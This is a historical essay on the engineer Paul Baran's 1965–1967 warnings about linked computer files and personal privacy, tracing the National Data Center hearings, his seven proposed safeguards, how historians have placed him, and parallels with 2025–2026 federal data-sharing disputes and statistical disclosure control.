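# Paul Baran as a precursor of technology-risk thinking: legacy and assessments

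## What did Paul Baran warn about in the 1960s?

From 1965, the American engineer Paul Baran (1926–2011) warned fellow engineers, and then Congress, that computers linked over telephone lines would endanger personal privacy. He said the people who designed such systems should build in protection before anyone came to harm. Baran is better known for working out, at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, much of what engineers now call packet switching, in which messages are cut into small blocks that travel independently through a network. The internet uses this method.

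Baran earned a degree in electrical engineering in 1949 and went to work testing parts at Eckert-Mauchly, an early computer maker. He left, as he told O'Neill in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (1990), because he had concluded that computers had no future, a mistake that taught him never to underestimate technology again. In 1959 he joined RAND, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force. The United States and the Soviet Union were then preparing nuclear missiles to launch at short notice, and the long-distance lines that would carry an order to fire, or to hold fire, could not survive an attack. That gave each side a reason to shoot first. Baran proposed a distributed network, a mesh with no central exchange. Each node would pass short standard blocks of data to whichever neighbor could take them. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared this mesh with more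 centralized networks and showed how much better it would keep working when an enemy destroyed nodes or links. RAND urged the Air Force to build it in 1965. According to History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran*, the Defense Department instead assigned the project to an agency whose staff had no digital experience, and Baran advised shelving the project. He began to warn about linked computers that same year, after spending the previous five years designing a network that could carry their data.

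### Time-sharing and the computer utility

In the early 1960s, most computer users handed in a job and came back later for the printout. *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, which described a new system at MIT, criticized this practice for cutting users off from cause and effect. The proposed remedy was time-sharing, in which many users work at once on one computer through remote terminals, usually over telephone lines. The central processor switches among their jobs so fast that each user has the illusion of a private machine, as Fano (1967) put it in *The Computer Utility and the Community*.

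Enthusiasts then imagined a computer utility that would sell computing over wires the way power companies sell electricity. Fano wanted it to serve also as a library, holding the community's books and journals and each member's current working papers. Unlike a fast calculator, such a machine would keep everyone's papers and let people query it from anywhere with a telephone. Baran worried about the stored files.

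### The National Data Center

The proposal that brought Baran before Congress came from economists. Federal agencies collected vast amounts of data on incomes, housing and jobs, and each agency kept its own. A committee of the Social Science Research Council, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, spent three years going from agency to agency. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that the committee found more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out what data existed. In April 1965 the committee recommended that the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that oversaw federal statistics, set up a National Data Center to hold federal statistical records in one computerized facility.

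Ruggles wanted above all to match records. *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976), a thesis for which Yorsz interviewed Ruggles and several other participants, gives an example. An economist wants to know how much families at each income level spend on a home. One agency has names and incomes, and another has names and house values. The economist isn't interested in any particular family, but someone has to match the two files family by family, so the names must stay in until the matching is done.

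The Budget Bureau asked a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to review the idea, and he delivered his report in November 1965. Dunn agreed with Ruggles about the problem but proposed a different solution. He argued that gathering tapes in one building would achieve little while every agency classified and formatted its data in its own way. He wanted common standards, so that any two files would match wherever they were stored, and a service office to run analyses for users. Most tapes could then stay where they were. But Dunn obscured this point by suggesting that the government start at once by collecting some 9,000 tapes, including tax and Social Security data. Congressmen took these to be the start of an enormous collection. Dunn later explained that he had only wanted to collect the tapes before the agencies destroyed them.

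Neither man treated privacy as a problem. Both described "disclosure", their term for the confidentiality rules that kept agencies from sharing records, as an obstacle to research. Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau official who had commissioned Dunn, told Congress the following summer that everyone involved had "sort of assumed that it really didn't have to be discussed". The assumption had some basis, since the Census Bureau had an excellent record of keeping individual answers secret, and statisticians had long kept their files apart from those of the police and the security agencies. Ruggles also intended the center to run analyses itself and release only totals. But the planners had not asked whether the custom of keeping files apart would survive once the files were easy to combine.

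Yorsz and Kraus both trace the proposal to the social scientists and the Budget Bureau, though some accounts credit it to President Lyndon Johnson. Kraus says Johnson's part was to announce, in December 1965, a third study of the question by a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen.

### The danger as Baran described it in 1965

Baran gave his talk *Communications, Computers and People* (1965) at a computer conference in Las Vegas in late 1965, about when Dunn submitted his report and some eight months before the House took up the matter. He discussed the full range of computer systems that governments and businesses were then building, and never mentioned the National Data Center. He presented these systems to an audience of engineers as a problem they would see coming before the public did.

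Baran began with the records that an ordinary life leaves behind, such as a birth certificate, hospital files, school grades, IQ tests, a Social Security card, a draft record, a driver's license and perhaps divorce papers. Moving companies listed people's furniture, and hotels kept their guests' names forever. These records already existed in 1965, but they were scattered, and a stranger who asked for them would most likely be refused. Anyone who really wanted them hired a private detective, who charged a lot and found little. On Baran's account, the expense of searching protected privacy more than the law did.

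Baran thought privacy could be lost without anyone setting out to abolish it, because each record-keeper would have a decent reason for wanting quick access to somebody else's files. A tax investigator wants to compare a man's return with those of his associates. A doctor wants a patient's full medical history. The Veterans Administration wants to check whether an ailment dates from military service, and a defense lawyer wants the arrest records of the witnesses on the other side. Record storage develops to meet these wants. An office first employs clerks to keep paper files, then moves the files into one computer that it reads from a single point, then adds terminals at many points because instant access is valuable. Interconnection follows, linking separate computer files so that one inquiry can draw on several. Anyone at a terminal can then assemble a dossier, a file that gathers records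 about one identifiable person from many sources, although nobody asked for a dossier system.

Baran worried that once detectives could reach a set of linked files, the price of damaging information about people, which he called the "cost-per-unit-dirt," would fall by orders of magnitude. Organized crime would have the money to exploit such files and could hire people with the skill, and blackmail would become cheap. The systems in use at the time did not trouble him, because the information was not very sensitive and few people could get at it. Insurers used them to look up policies, police to trace license plates and outstanding warrants, and shops to check the credit of people who paid by check.

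Baran thought new retrieval techniques would make this worse by drawing chains of relationships from any person to any other person, organization or event. A search might lead from a candidate for office to a business partner, and from the partner to a brother with an arrest record. Every link in the chain could be accurate and the chain could still prove nothing. But Baran argued that people decide on thin evidence all the time and would jump to conclusions here too. From his own field, he added that the telephone network did not protect what passed over it, although people commonly believed it did.

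Baran's warning was a forecast. He offered no figures for the fall in price and no case in which someone had already abused a linked file. He invoked *1984* and Big Brother, but the abusers in his argument are mostly blackmailers, gangsters and political operatives. Government agencies appear chiefly as ordinary users with ordinary reasons. By Baran's reasoning, Dunn's scheme was hardly safer than the other one before the Budget Bureau, even though it left most tapes with the agencies, because files that match and can be moved don't need to be kept in the same building.

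### Seven safeguards

Baran wanted safeguards in place before people had cause to complain. He thought the engineers who built a system understood it best and should protect it while designing it, and he expected little from software patches added afterward. He had little faith in laws alone, and he admitted that protection would cost money.

Baran used the telephone as an example. Crank and obscene calls had become so common in Washington that legislators raised the fine from $10 to $500, but this deterred few callers because the police rarely caught them. Baran proposed a button on the telephone that would connect the call to recorders at the police station and send the caller's name and address to the nearest patrol car. The new electronic exchanges could do this fairly easily, but the old electromechanical ones could not do it at a reasonable price because nobody had asked for it when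 engineers designed them. The example is odd for a talk about privacy, since the button protects the person who answers by removing every caller's anonymity, an effect Baran did not discuss.

For computer files he proposed seven safeguards, his word for protective measures that engineers design into a system. He called the list open-ended.

1. Encrypt the communications lines that carry potentially embarrassing data. The code need not be unbreakable. It only has to make listening in more trouble than it is worth.
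2. Encrypt the stored files as well, under the control of a key, so that someone who gets into the storage finds nothing readable.
3. Have outsiders inspect the programs that run the files, at random times. They look for a "secret door", a hidden routine through which a programmer or an accomplice could pull out records by sending a password.
4. Before connecting separate file systems, work out precise rules about which system may put questions to which, and about what.
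5. Make the system notice abnormal requests, such as a rush of inquiries about one file or an unusual number of cross-file inquiries from one source, and pass them to a human operator.
6. Record where every request comes from.
7. Audit the requests, and tell the authorities when they point to misuse.

Encryption and inspection (1 to 3) keep unauthorized people out of the system. The other four deal with the harder problem of misuse by authorized users.

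Suppose a private detective pays a clerk in a state licensing office to find everything he can about a woman running for the school board. The clerk uses his work terminal to look her up in his own office's file. He does such searches all day, and the system only records which terminal made the request (safeguard 6). He then tries the hospital's file. If the links between the two systems were set up with proper rules, the hospital's computer blocks the request, because a licensing office has no business there (safeguard 4). He can open court and credit files, since licensing boards do look into applicants' character, and he searches half a dozen of them in an afternoon. The burst of cross-file requests from one terminal triggers a warning to an operator (safeguard 5).

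The clerk still lacks the medical records, so he tries cruder methods. He taps the hospital's telephone line, but the data is scrambled (safeguard 1). A stolen copy of the hospital's tape is scrambled too (safeguard 2). A friend who programs for the hospital then adds a few lines that open the file to a private password, which works until an outside inspector reads the program (safeguard 3). Some weeks later, an auditor checking the list of requests finds that the licensing office looked up a woman in six different files, though she never applied for a license, and calls the police (safeguard 7).

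A patient clerk would be harder to catch. If he asked one question a week, each with a plausible excuse, he would break no rule and set off no alarm. Only the audit could catch him, and only if the auditor knew what to look for. The scheme also needs an honest operator to receive the warnings and an honest authority to act on them. If the authority itself is misusing the files, Baran's scheme leaves no one to report it to.

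### Before the Gallagher subcommittee

Congress first heard about the National Data Center in June 1966, when Dunn testified for a few hours at a Senate subcommittee hearing that was mainly about wiretapping. The next month Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat who had recently investigated personality tests in federal hiring, held three days of House subcommittee hearings on the proposal. Yorsz lists eight witnesses. Vance Packard, the author of *The Naked Society*, and the Yale law professor Charles Reich spoke on 26 July. Bowman, Ruggles and Dunn defended the idea on 27 July, though Bowman did so without much enthusiasm. On 28 July the subcommittee heard two computer experts, Baran and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, and then Robert Gallati, who ran New York State's criminal intelligence system and mostly described how it worked.

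Baran's testimony in Washington largely repeated his 1965 Las Vegas talk. Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes a sentence from the testimony on the danger that interconnected remote-access systems pose to privacy, and the same sentence opens Baran's argument in the Las Vegas paper. Excerpts in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) show that he also repeated the seven safeguards almost word for word, with small changes. Systems should now "verify and record" the source of a request, where in 1965 they only had to record it, and the ground rules were now for when file systems would be interconnected "on a widespread basis". His one change of stance was to say that the computer industry should build the safeguards, where in Las Vegas he had said that "we" should.

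Two days before, Packard had also talked about the "trail of records" that people leave behind and mentioned moving companies' inventories of household goods. He may have come across Baran's talk. But Packard had published a book on privacy in 1964, a year before Baran spoke, and the resemblance alone is not enough to show who influenced whom.

The subcommittee mainly wanted to know from its two experts whether engineers could make a data center safe. Baran and Squires described encryption, programs that would refuse to release data on individuals, and monitoring to catch anyone who requested statistics on smaller and smaller groups until a group contained one person. None of these, they said, would stop a reasonably clever programmer who had access to the machine and enough time. Baran had worked on secure military systems, and he concluded, as Yorsz reports, that designers could not make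 intrusion impossible. At best, they could make it so expensive that the information would not repay the effort. This closely fits the 1965 talk. If high costs had protected privacy in the age of paper, and linked computers were about to lower those costs, then safeguards were a way to raise them again.

Dunn had said much the same the day before. He granted that someone could always break in, but he expected a well-designed center to send intruders looking elsewhere. He therefore supported going ahead, while Gallagher and his colleagues thought the possibility of a break-in was reason to stop. Yorsz concludes that the two sides had no important technical disagreement and differed over how to weigh efficiency against privacy. Baran's evidence therefore supported the case against the center but did not decide it, especially since none of the three congressmen had favored the plan when the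 hearings began.

Almost all the newspapers opposed the National Data Center. It had little support inside the government from the start, and the chief statistician of the Census Bureau thought large-scale centralization unnecessary and inefficient. The Kaysen task force recommended the center again in October 1966 but got almost no response. In March 1967 Gallagher announced that the director of the Budget Bureau had promised to take no further action until the consequences had been fully studied, and the government never built the center.

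Baran seems to have thought that the hearings had done some good. In a footnote to the printed version of his Las Vegas talk, he mentioned the interest and action that followed them and called many of his own words obsolete. But he was still worried. In the month of Gallagher's announcement, he told a workshop on mental health, in *Remarks on the Question of Privacy Raised by the Automation of Mental Health Records* (1967), that time-shared files would at first lack safeguards to match the sensitivity of their contents.

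## Where do historians of privacy and computing place him?

Baran has a secure place in the history of computing for his work on packet switching, but a much smaller one in the history of privacy. Although he testified at the hearings that helped stop the National Data Center, the fullest treatment of him in accounts of the center is about a page long, and several writers never name him.

### Accounts of the National Data Center

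Yorsz's page on Baran also covers Burton Squires, the other computer expert who testified. Yorsz wanted to know how the federal government came to reject a promising technology. He expected to find an early case of technology assessment, in which experts study an invention's likely effects before anyone adopts it, but he found a political quarrel. In his account, Baran explained a technical point that nobody disputed. Yorsz also describes the argument that people are safer while their records stay scattered. This argument was central to Baran's 1965 talk, but Yorsz connects it with Vance Packard, Charles Reich and Congressman Gallagher.

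Kraus, who worked at the Census Bureau, doesn't name Baran in her 37 pages. She lists the House witnesses as Ruggles, Dunn, Bowman and "several authors and scholars of privacy", which leaves out engineers. Her subject is federal statistics, and she uses the planners' memos to follow their attempts to understand the backlash. Dunn wrote in one memo, after testifying in the Senate, that he hadn't "the foggiest idea what kicked it off".

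Acker's *How “Archive” Became a Verb* (2025), an essay on how control of personal data passed from public institutions to companies, also doesn't mention Baran. History News Network's *America’s Privacy Policy*, which traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to fears about computers as much as to Watergate, doesn't mention him either and ends with Packard.

Holt quotes Baran in one sentence of *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, an excerpt from her book *Cloud Policy*. She had used the same quotation in her 2022 essay for Flow. She introduces him as one of the internet's original network architects and takes his warning about interconnected "remote-access computer systems" as a glimpse of the cloud, meaning storage and computing that companies sell over the internet. The comparison is fair, because the computer utility of the 1960s was much the same idea.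 But the introduction gives him a standing he didn't yet have in July 1966. Nobody had built a network to his design, and the congressmen were listening to a RAND engineer who knew about secure military systems.

### Packard, Miller and Westin

Three other men became the public voices on computers and privacy. Packard was already a best-selling author when he published *The Naked Society* in 1964. At the 1966 hearings he spoke of a "suffocating sense of surveillance", a phrase repeated in the House committee's 1968 report, which Holt also quotes. The report held that the computer community, as well as the government, had a duty to protect privacy. Baran had asked for that, though the passage Holt quotes doesn't refer to him in particular.

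Arthur Miller, a law professor, testified in the Senate in March 1967 and attacked the National Data Center in *The Atlantic* that November. Gallagher had heard Baran in person, but he adapted part of his 1967 speech to the American Bar Association from Miller's Senate statement. Miller later recounted the Center's defeat in his book *The Assault on Privacy* (1971). He and Packard wrote for the general public, while Baran spoke mostly to engineers and other professionals.

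Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others learn things about them, a definition Holt still finds useful. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003), Westin also recognized a privacy claim for social groups and a limited, mostly temporary one for government. Quinlan, writing for an association of privacy professionals, says the field came to regard the 1967 book as seminal.

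Baran had asked how much it costs to find something out about a person, while Westin asked who gets to decide whether that information is shared. Suppose a moving company sells its inventory of a family's furniture to a department store. Nobody has tapped a line or bribed a clerk, and Baran's seven safeguards would allow the exchange if the two firms had agreed on it beforehand. By Westin's definition, the family has lost some privacy because it had no say. A lawyer could build a right on that definition more easily than on a list of engineering measures, which may partly explain why Westin's name lasted in this field. His book came out a year after Baran testified, so he could have drawn on Baran, but the dates alone don't show that he did.

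Computer scientists did read Baran on privacy. Hoffman's 1969 survey of the technical and legal literature, *Computers and Privacy*, credits him with posing the "balance problem" of how to get the greatest benefit from data banks with the least danger. That is very close to the wording of Baran's *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, his 1967 talk to mental health professionals.

### His colleagues at RAND

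Several people at RAND worked on the same problem, including Willis Ware, who had taught Baran at UCLA. Baran took night classes there in the 1950s while working for Hughes Aircraft, and he told O'Neill that Ware was a "super communicator" who could explain the ideas behind digital computers.

In April 1967 Ware chaired a session on protecting shared computers at a conference in Atlantic City. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, treated leaks from such machines as a single problem, which the military called security and civilians called privacy. Law and practice were both less settled on the civilian side. He reviewed the weak points, from staff and software to telephone lines, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might one day target a computer network. His RAND colleagues Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, worked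 out countermeasures, such as one-time passwords and checks on sessions that run too long. They thought designers could make the cost of protection proportional to the amount a customer wanted. The session also included a paper on a time-sharing system that the National Security Agency was already running with full access controls. Gallagher spoke at the same conference about the National Data Center.

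In *RAND and the Information Evolution*, a history of computing at RAND, Ware (2008) says that the Atlantic City session first brought computer security out of the classified world and into public view. That goes too far, because Baran had raised much the same dangers with engineers in 1965 and with Congress in July 1966. The session did, however, include a working system and detailed countermeasures, which Baran's list of seven safeguards lacked. Ware traces the concern back to conversations at RAND in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Baran is not among the half a dozen participants he names.

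Paul Armer, who headed RAND's computer sciences department for a time, took the subject back to Congress in February 1968. In *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (Armer 1968), he asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that nearly every purchase went through a computer. He said that how much such a system would reveal depended on four things: the share of purchases it recorded, the detail it kept about each, how far it centralized the records, and how quickly it transmitted them. Armer did not mention Baran, but he gave the same warning Baran had given in 1965, that computers were making it cheaper to assemble a dossier from scattered records.

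Armer recalled running a salary survey in which companies sent in punched cards without names. When he sorted the cards by salary and picked up the top ten, he knew at once who all ten people were. He also told of an airline employee who, trying to be helpful, gave a stranger a passenger's complete itinerary.

Armer complained that privacy had no organized constituency. A few members of Congress, some isolated scholars and writers, and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke up for it, and hardly anyone paid for research. He called Westin's book "monumental" and noted that a private foundation had funded it. The little research RAND had done either grew out of military security work or was paid for with RAND's own funds. Armer also gave the senators an annotated bibliography on privacy and computers by his colleague Annette Harrison, so long that the chairman agreed to print only parts of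 it. Historians later found the bibliography useful, and Yorsz refers readers to it for press coverage of the Center.

Baran left RAND in 1968 and helped found the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization. After that, Ware did the most to carry RAND's concern into policy. When a defense contractor in St. Louis wanted to let local businesses use a computer that also held classified work on a fighter plane, the Defense Department set up a committee under Ware to decide how to do that safely. The committee reported in January 1970. Ware then joined a committee on personal records and later became its chair. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, had appointed it because he was worried about the spread of Social Security numbers as identifiers. In 1973 this committee published the Fair Information Practices, on which Congress based much of the Privacy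 Act. Ware was later vice chair of the federal commission that studied privacy until 1977.

Baran has no part in Ware's account of how the code originated. As Ware remembers it, the idea came from David Martin, the committee's executive director, who outlined it to him one Friday night, probably in December 1972. The members drew up a list of possible rules the next day. Martin named the code a few months later, after a visitor remarked that it sounded like fair labor practices. Ware thanks Baran for a generous grant toward publishing the book that contains this account, and he gives packet switching its own essay, but he never mentions Baran in the pages on security and privacy.

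### Did the victory over the Center backfire?

Miller doubted early on that the defenders of privacy had won much, calling their success against the National Data Center "largely a Pyrrhic one" in *The Assault on Privacy*. Acker explains that he worried about industry's records as well as the government's. Government records alone gave him reason for doubt. Gallagher complained in 1970 that agencies were setting up slightly smaller versions of the Center, including an Army data bank on protest groups. According to Kraus, a Senate study begun in 1971 counted 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals.

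Recent writers have drawn a larger argument about companies from this. The historian Margaret O'Mara made it most sharply in a late 2018 newspaper article, *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s*. She argues that privacy campaigners demanded to know what organizations collected when they should have limited the collecting, and that they regulated government but left business alone. In her view, those choices allowed today's technology companies to grow as large as they are. Holt says that fear of the state kept legislators from seeing the danger of leaving data in private hands, and that corporations filled the gap. Acker adds that very little of the 1966 hearings dealt with insurers, credit bureaus, polling firms and advertising agencies. *The Computermen*, an episode of the historian Jill Lepore's podcast *The Last Archive*, treats the Center as a missed chance to make rules about data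 before the internet took off.

They are right that American law left most private data collection alone, but it is much harder to show that the defeat of the Center caused this. The Center would have held government statistics, and none of the eight functions the Kaysen task force listed for it included any say over the files of private companies. Credit bureaus and advertisers could have gone on collecting whatever they liked. Lepore's version is easier to believe, since a working Center would have needed rules and Congress might have extended them to other data banks, though nobody can know whether it would have.

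Legislators also saw more than Holt allows. Her own evidence includes a 1968 magazine interview in which Gallagher listed credit bureaus and hospitals among the small data centers that somebody could link together. On the morning Armer told senators about credit cards and airlines, Westin had already testified about credit bureaus, and in 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act to regulate them. (Holt also credits Senator Edward Long with a warning that went unheeded, about a Frankenstein monster that would result if "individual, private interests were ignored". He seems to have meant the interests of private individuals, which is a different point.)

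Ware's proposals show when the scope of the law narrowed. Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, thought the government might have to regulate data banks because their operators worked for profit and might neither know nor care what clients did with the data. Ware (1973), in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, described a code that would cover every automated system holding personal data, with civil and criminal penalties. A year later Ware (1974), in *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, proposed a general law for the public sector only, and separate laws for private business as problems came to light. By then the Center had been abandoned for years. History News Network reports that some senators thought a government commission inspecting companies' files would be as bad as the FBI's secret campaign against political activists. Congress considered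 regulating business more broadly and decided not to, which may have been a mistake.

The historian Sarah Igo gives the Center a smaller role. In *The Known Citizen* (2018), as History News Network summarizes it, she argues that the proposal gave people a focus for the unease they already felt about computerized records. If so, its defeat was less of a turning point than the other writers suppose. Igo shares some of their doubts about what followed. The Privacy Act relied on transparency, which meant producing still more data about the data, and she thinks this may have encouraged data collection.

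Baran's 1965 talk covered companies' files as well as the government's. *On the future computer era*, an online post by dredmorbius, reproduces the abstract of a 1968 paper in which Baran gave three causes for the harm that computerized record-keeping was doing to society: people counted only what was easy to count, relied on scores where they should have used judgment, and used information to maximize private profit.

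Baran saw the danger from private business more clearly than most people at the congressional hearings, but he left much of the remedy to the industry and its engineers. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* quotes him telling Congress what the industry must do if it "is to avoid external regulation", so he was offering safeguards partly as a way for companies to keep the government out. In *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy* (1968), he observed that engineers learn to do a job as cheaply as possible and so tend to ignore privacy. No organization could enforce a code of ethics on them, and he proposed changing what engineering schools taught. He had at least considered legal control, since he titled another paper of those years *The Coming Computer Utility: Laissez-Faire, Licensing, or Regulation?*

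### Packet switching and the forgotten papers

People know Baran for packet switching largely because the internet exists and the National Data Center doesn't. Anyone who studies the internet's origins soon reaches his network design, but a historian can explain why the government never built the Center entirely through economists and congressmen, as Kraus does.

The way historians collected Baran's memories also affected where they place him. O'Neill interviewed him in 1990 for a project on how the Defense Department's research agency had influenced computer science. The interview's abstract lists his schooling, his early jobs, the network design, the objections to it and his dealings with the agency's network builders, but it doesn't mention privacy or the 1966 hearings.

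His network reports were also easier to get. In *Baran on Net Security*, Young (1996) told the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who promoted encryption, that RAND had posted online eleven "classics" on distributed communications, most of them by Baran. Young recommended them as background to the debate at the time on secrecy and cryptography, and copied out the contents of the volume on security. These readers cared a great deal about privacy, and they were meeting Baran through his plans for a military network.

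The social papers reached the web much later. Around 2018 a post on the discussion site Tildes, *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy*, listed a group of Baran's papers from 1968, on subjects ranging from privacy to coded gun barrels that would discourage the illegal use of small arms. The writer thanked RAND and said that one can sometimes get what one wants "by asking nicely", so RAND had apparently put the papers online on request. dredmorbius introduced another of the papers on the same site, in a post that got seven votes. *On authors who were publishing information technology panopticon concerns in the 1980s*, a separate list by dredmorbius of early writers on computer surveillance, puts Baran first and Ware second. In January 2020 a blogger on the history of information security came across the testimony and judged some of it consistent with modern practice.

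## Which of his warnings anticipated later debates on surveillance and data governance?

Baran's best forecast was that record-keepers would link their files for sensible reasons and deal with protection later. In March 1967 he told the workshop on mental health records that they would link them "for both economy and performance". Federal agencies were matching one another's files by computer in the late 1970s, so widely that Congress regulated the practice in 1988. In 2025 the government began a new effort to combine its databases, citing much the same reasons.

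### Linked files

In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office led by Elon Musk, to cut costs and modernize government software. Its staff soon had access to databases across the government. In March his executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* directed agencies to share unclassified records with one another. GovExec (2026) reported lawsuits over DOGE's access to data at the Treasury, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and elsewhere. Whistleblowers also said that DOGE had kept Social Security data on a vulnerable cloud server. If they are right, protection of the data lagged behind access to it, as Baran expected.

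One suit concerned the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act of 1974, one on disclosing records and one on keeping them secure. The government had cited modernization as its justification, but Cote found nothing in the record to support that. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' view of the ruling; Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents them.

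OPM had given 20 people administrator-level access, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). They hadn't completed the required privacy training, and the agency couldn't show that they needed so much access. OPM has since withdrawn that access. Judge Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and the plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

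The government has done better so far with SAVE, a Homeland Security system long used to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records so that states could search their voter rolls for noncitizens. The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued that September over the merging of data from several government databases. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the administration had unlawfully created a centralized database of personal records (CBS News, *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*). An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling. On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government use the system for now (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*).

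Baran was right about how records would come to be linked but mostly wrong about who would cause trouble. He expected blackmailers and gangsters to get into files that officials used for ordinary purposes. But the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) didn't need bribery to get into the Office of Personnel Management, because the agency itself gave it access.

SAVE is harder to place. It certainly involves interconnection, since one query about a voter can draw on both immigration and Social Security files. But *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports appeals court judge Gregory Katsas's argument that SAVE only returned information about people whom the states had already identified, and gave the states no Social Security numbers. On that account, a state gets an answer about citizenship, which is far less than a dossier. Baran had asked for "sensible,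 precise ground rules" on which systems may query which, but he did not say what the rules should be, and the judges now disagree about that.

### Protecting the file and protecting the person

Baran's seven safeguards would have given little protection at OPM. Encryption doesn't stop someone who has an administrator's account. A log would have recorded what the DOGE staff looked at, and an auditor might have reported it to the same officials who had given them access. The employees' union had more success with the Privacy Act because it could sue OPM.

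The list is still sound engineering, though, and parts of it are now law. The Privacy Act requires agencies to protect records with technical safeguards and to keep an account of most disclosures to outsiders, which is close to Baran's idea of recording where each request came from. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is even closer to his list. Article 25 requires organizations to design protection into a system from the start. Article 32 mentions encryption and requires security proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. Baran had considered a law against building unprotected systems, but in the talk printed in AFIPS (1967), the conference proceedings, he called the idea "viscerally unsatisfying" because it would need another government agency.

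Baran's list of safeguards gives no role to the person whose record it is. If the clerk at the licensing office looks up the school board candidate in six files, an auditor may notice and call the police, but nobody has to tell the candidate. And if the hospital has mixed up her chart with somebody else's, encryption will protect the record without correcting the mistake.

The Fair Information Practices of 1973 addressed both problems. They set out five rules:

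- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organization uses it.
- They must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- They must be able to correct a record.
- The organization must make sure the data is reliable and take precautions against misuse.

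Only the last rule overlaps much with Baran's safeguards. The Privacy Act made these principles law for federal agencies, with many exceptions. It also limited collection by allowing an agency to keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its job. The GDPR has a similar limit that also applies to companies. In his 1965 talk, Baran marveled at how many records people leave behind, but none of his seven safeguards would have reduced the number.

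The Privacy Act is weaker than its first sponsors wanted. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) describes a bill that would have let anyone harmed by a violation ask a court to stop it. Courts have read the law Congress passed as letting a judge order an agency to show or correct a record, but not as giving judges a general power to stop an agency from sharing one.

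Several members of Congress now want to repair the Privacy Act. The U.S. Senate's *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Ron Wyden and three other senators, went to committee in March 2025. It would make officials easier to sue and raise the penalties, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Wyden, Markey, Merkley and Van Hollen Release Bill to Protect Americans*. Representative Lori Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) makes ten recommendations, including more use of privacy-protecting technology.

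On 3 December 2026 Representative April McClain Delaney introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act. It would let courts order agencies to stop sharing data, roughly as the senators proposed in 1974, and would reinstate reports to Congress, according to her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026). Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

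### Could a computer release only statistics?

Flow quotes Frank Horton, a New York Republican on Gallagher's subcommittee, comparing the matter with the dawn of the nuclear age. At the July 1966 hearings, Horton asked Baran whether engineers could design a system that released statistics but revealed nothing about individuals. Such a system would have removed most of the objections to the National Data Center.

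Perhaps, Baran replied, if you know in advance every question you will want to ask. Otherwise you have to keep the raw records. Horton then asked whether Congress could pass a law requiring a foolproof machine. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* reproduces the answer: "'Foolproof' is a rough word." Engineers could make it difficult to get at individuals, Baran said, but nobody had yet examined how well that would work. Both men agreed that any law would depend on the state of the art, which was changing fast. Baran thought future computers might be 10,000 times as powerful. (That was far too low. A modern phone beats the fastest computer of 1966 by more than that.)

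He was right about the raw records, but there is a second difficulty, which he didn't mention in that exchange. A machine that only ever releases totals can still give people away. Suppose a data center refuses any question about fewer than ten people, and someone asks about the doctors in one county:

| Group | Number of doctors | Combined income |
|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 40 | $1,000,000 |
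| Men | 25 | $650,000 |
| Aged 30 or over | 32 | $850,000 |
| Men aged 30 or over | 18 | $512,000 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 15 women who earn $350,000 between them. Subtracting the fourth from the third leaves 14 women aged 30 or over who earn $338,000 between them. The one remaining woman is under 30 and earns $12,000, so anyone who knows the county's only young woman doctor can work out her income.

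Baran and Squires proposed watching for people who asked about smaller and smaller groups. This questioner never asks about fewer than 18 doctors, and any two of the groups differ by at least seven people. A real statistical agency publishes millions of overlapping totals, and a computer can solve for many people's data at once.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone allowed to ask enough questions of this kind can rebuild almost the whole file, unless the answers contain substantial errors. So the usual defense is to add errors on purpose. If the center shifted each total in the table at random by up to $10,000, an economist would be off by at most 2 percent. But the young doctor's income depends on all four totals, so someone calculating it could get anything from minus $28,000 to $52,000.

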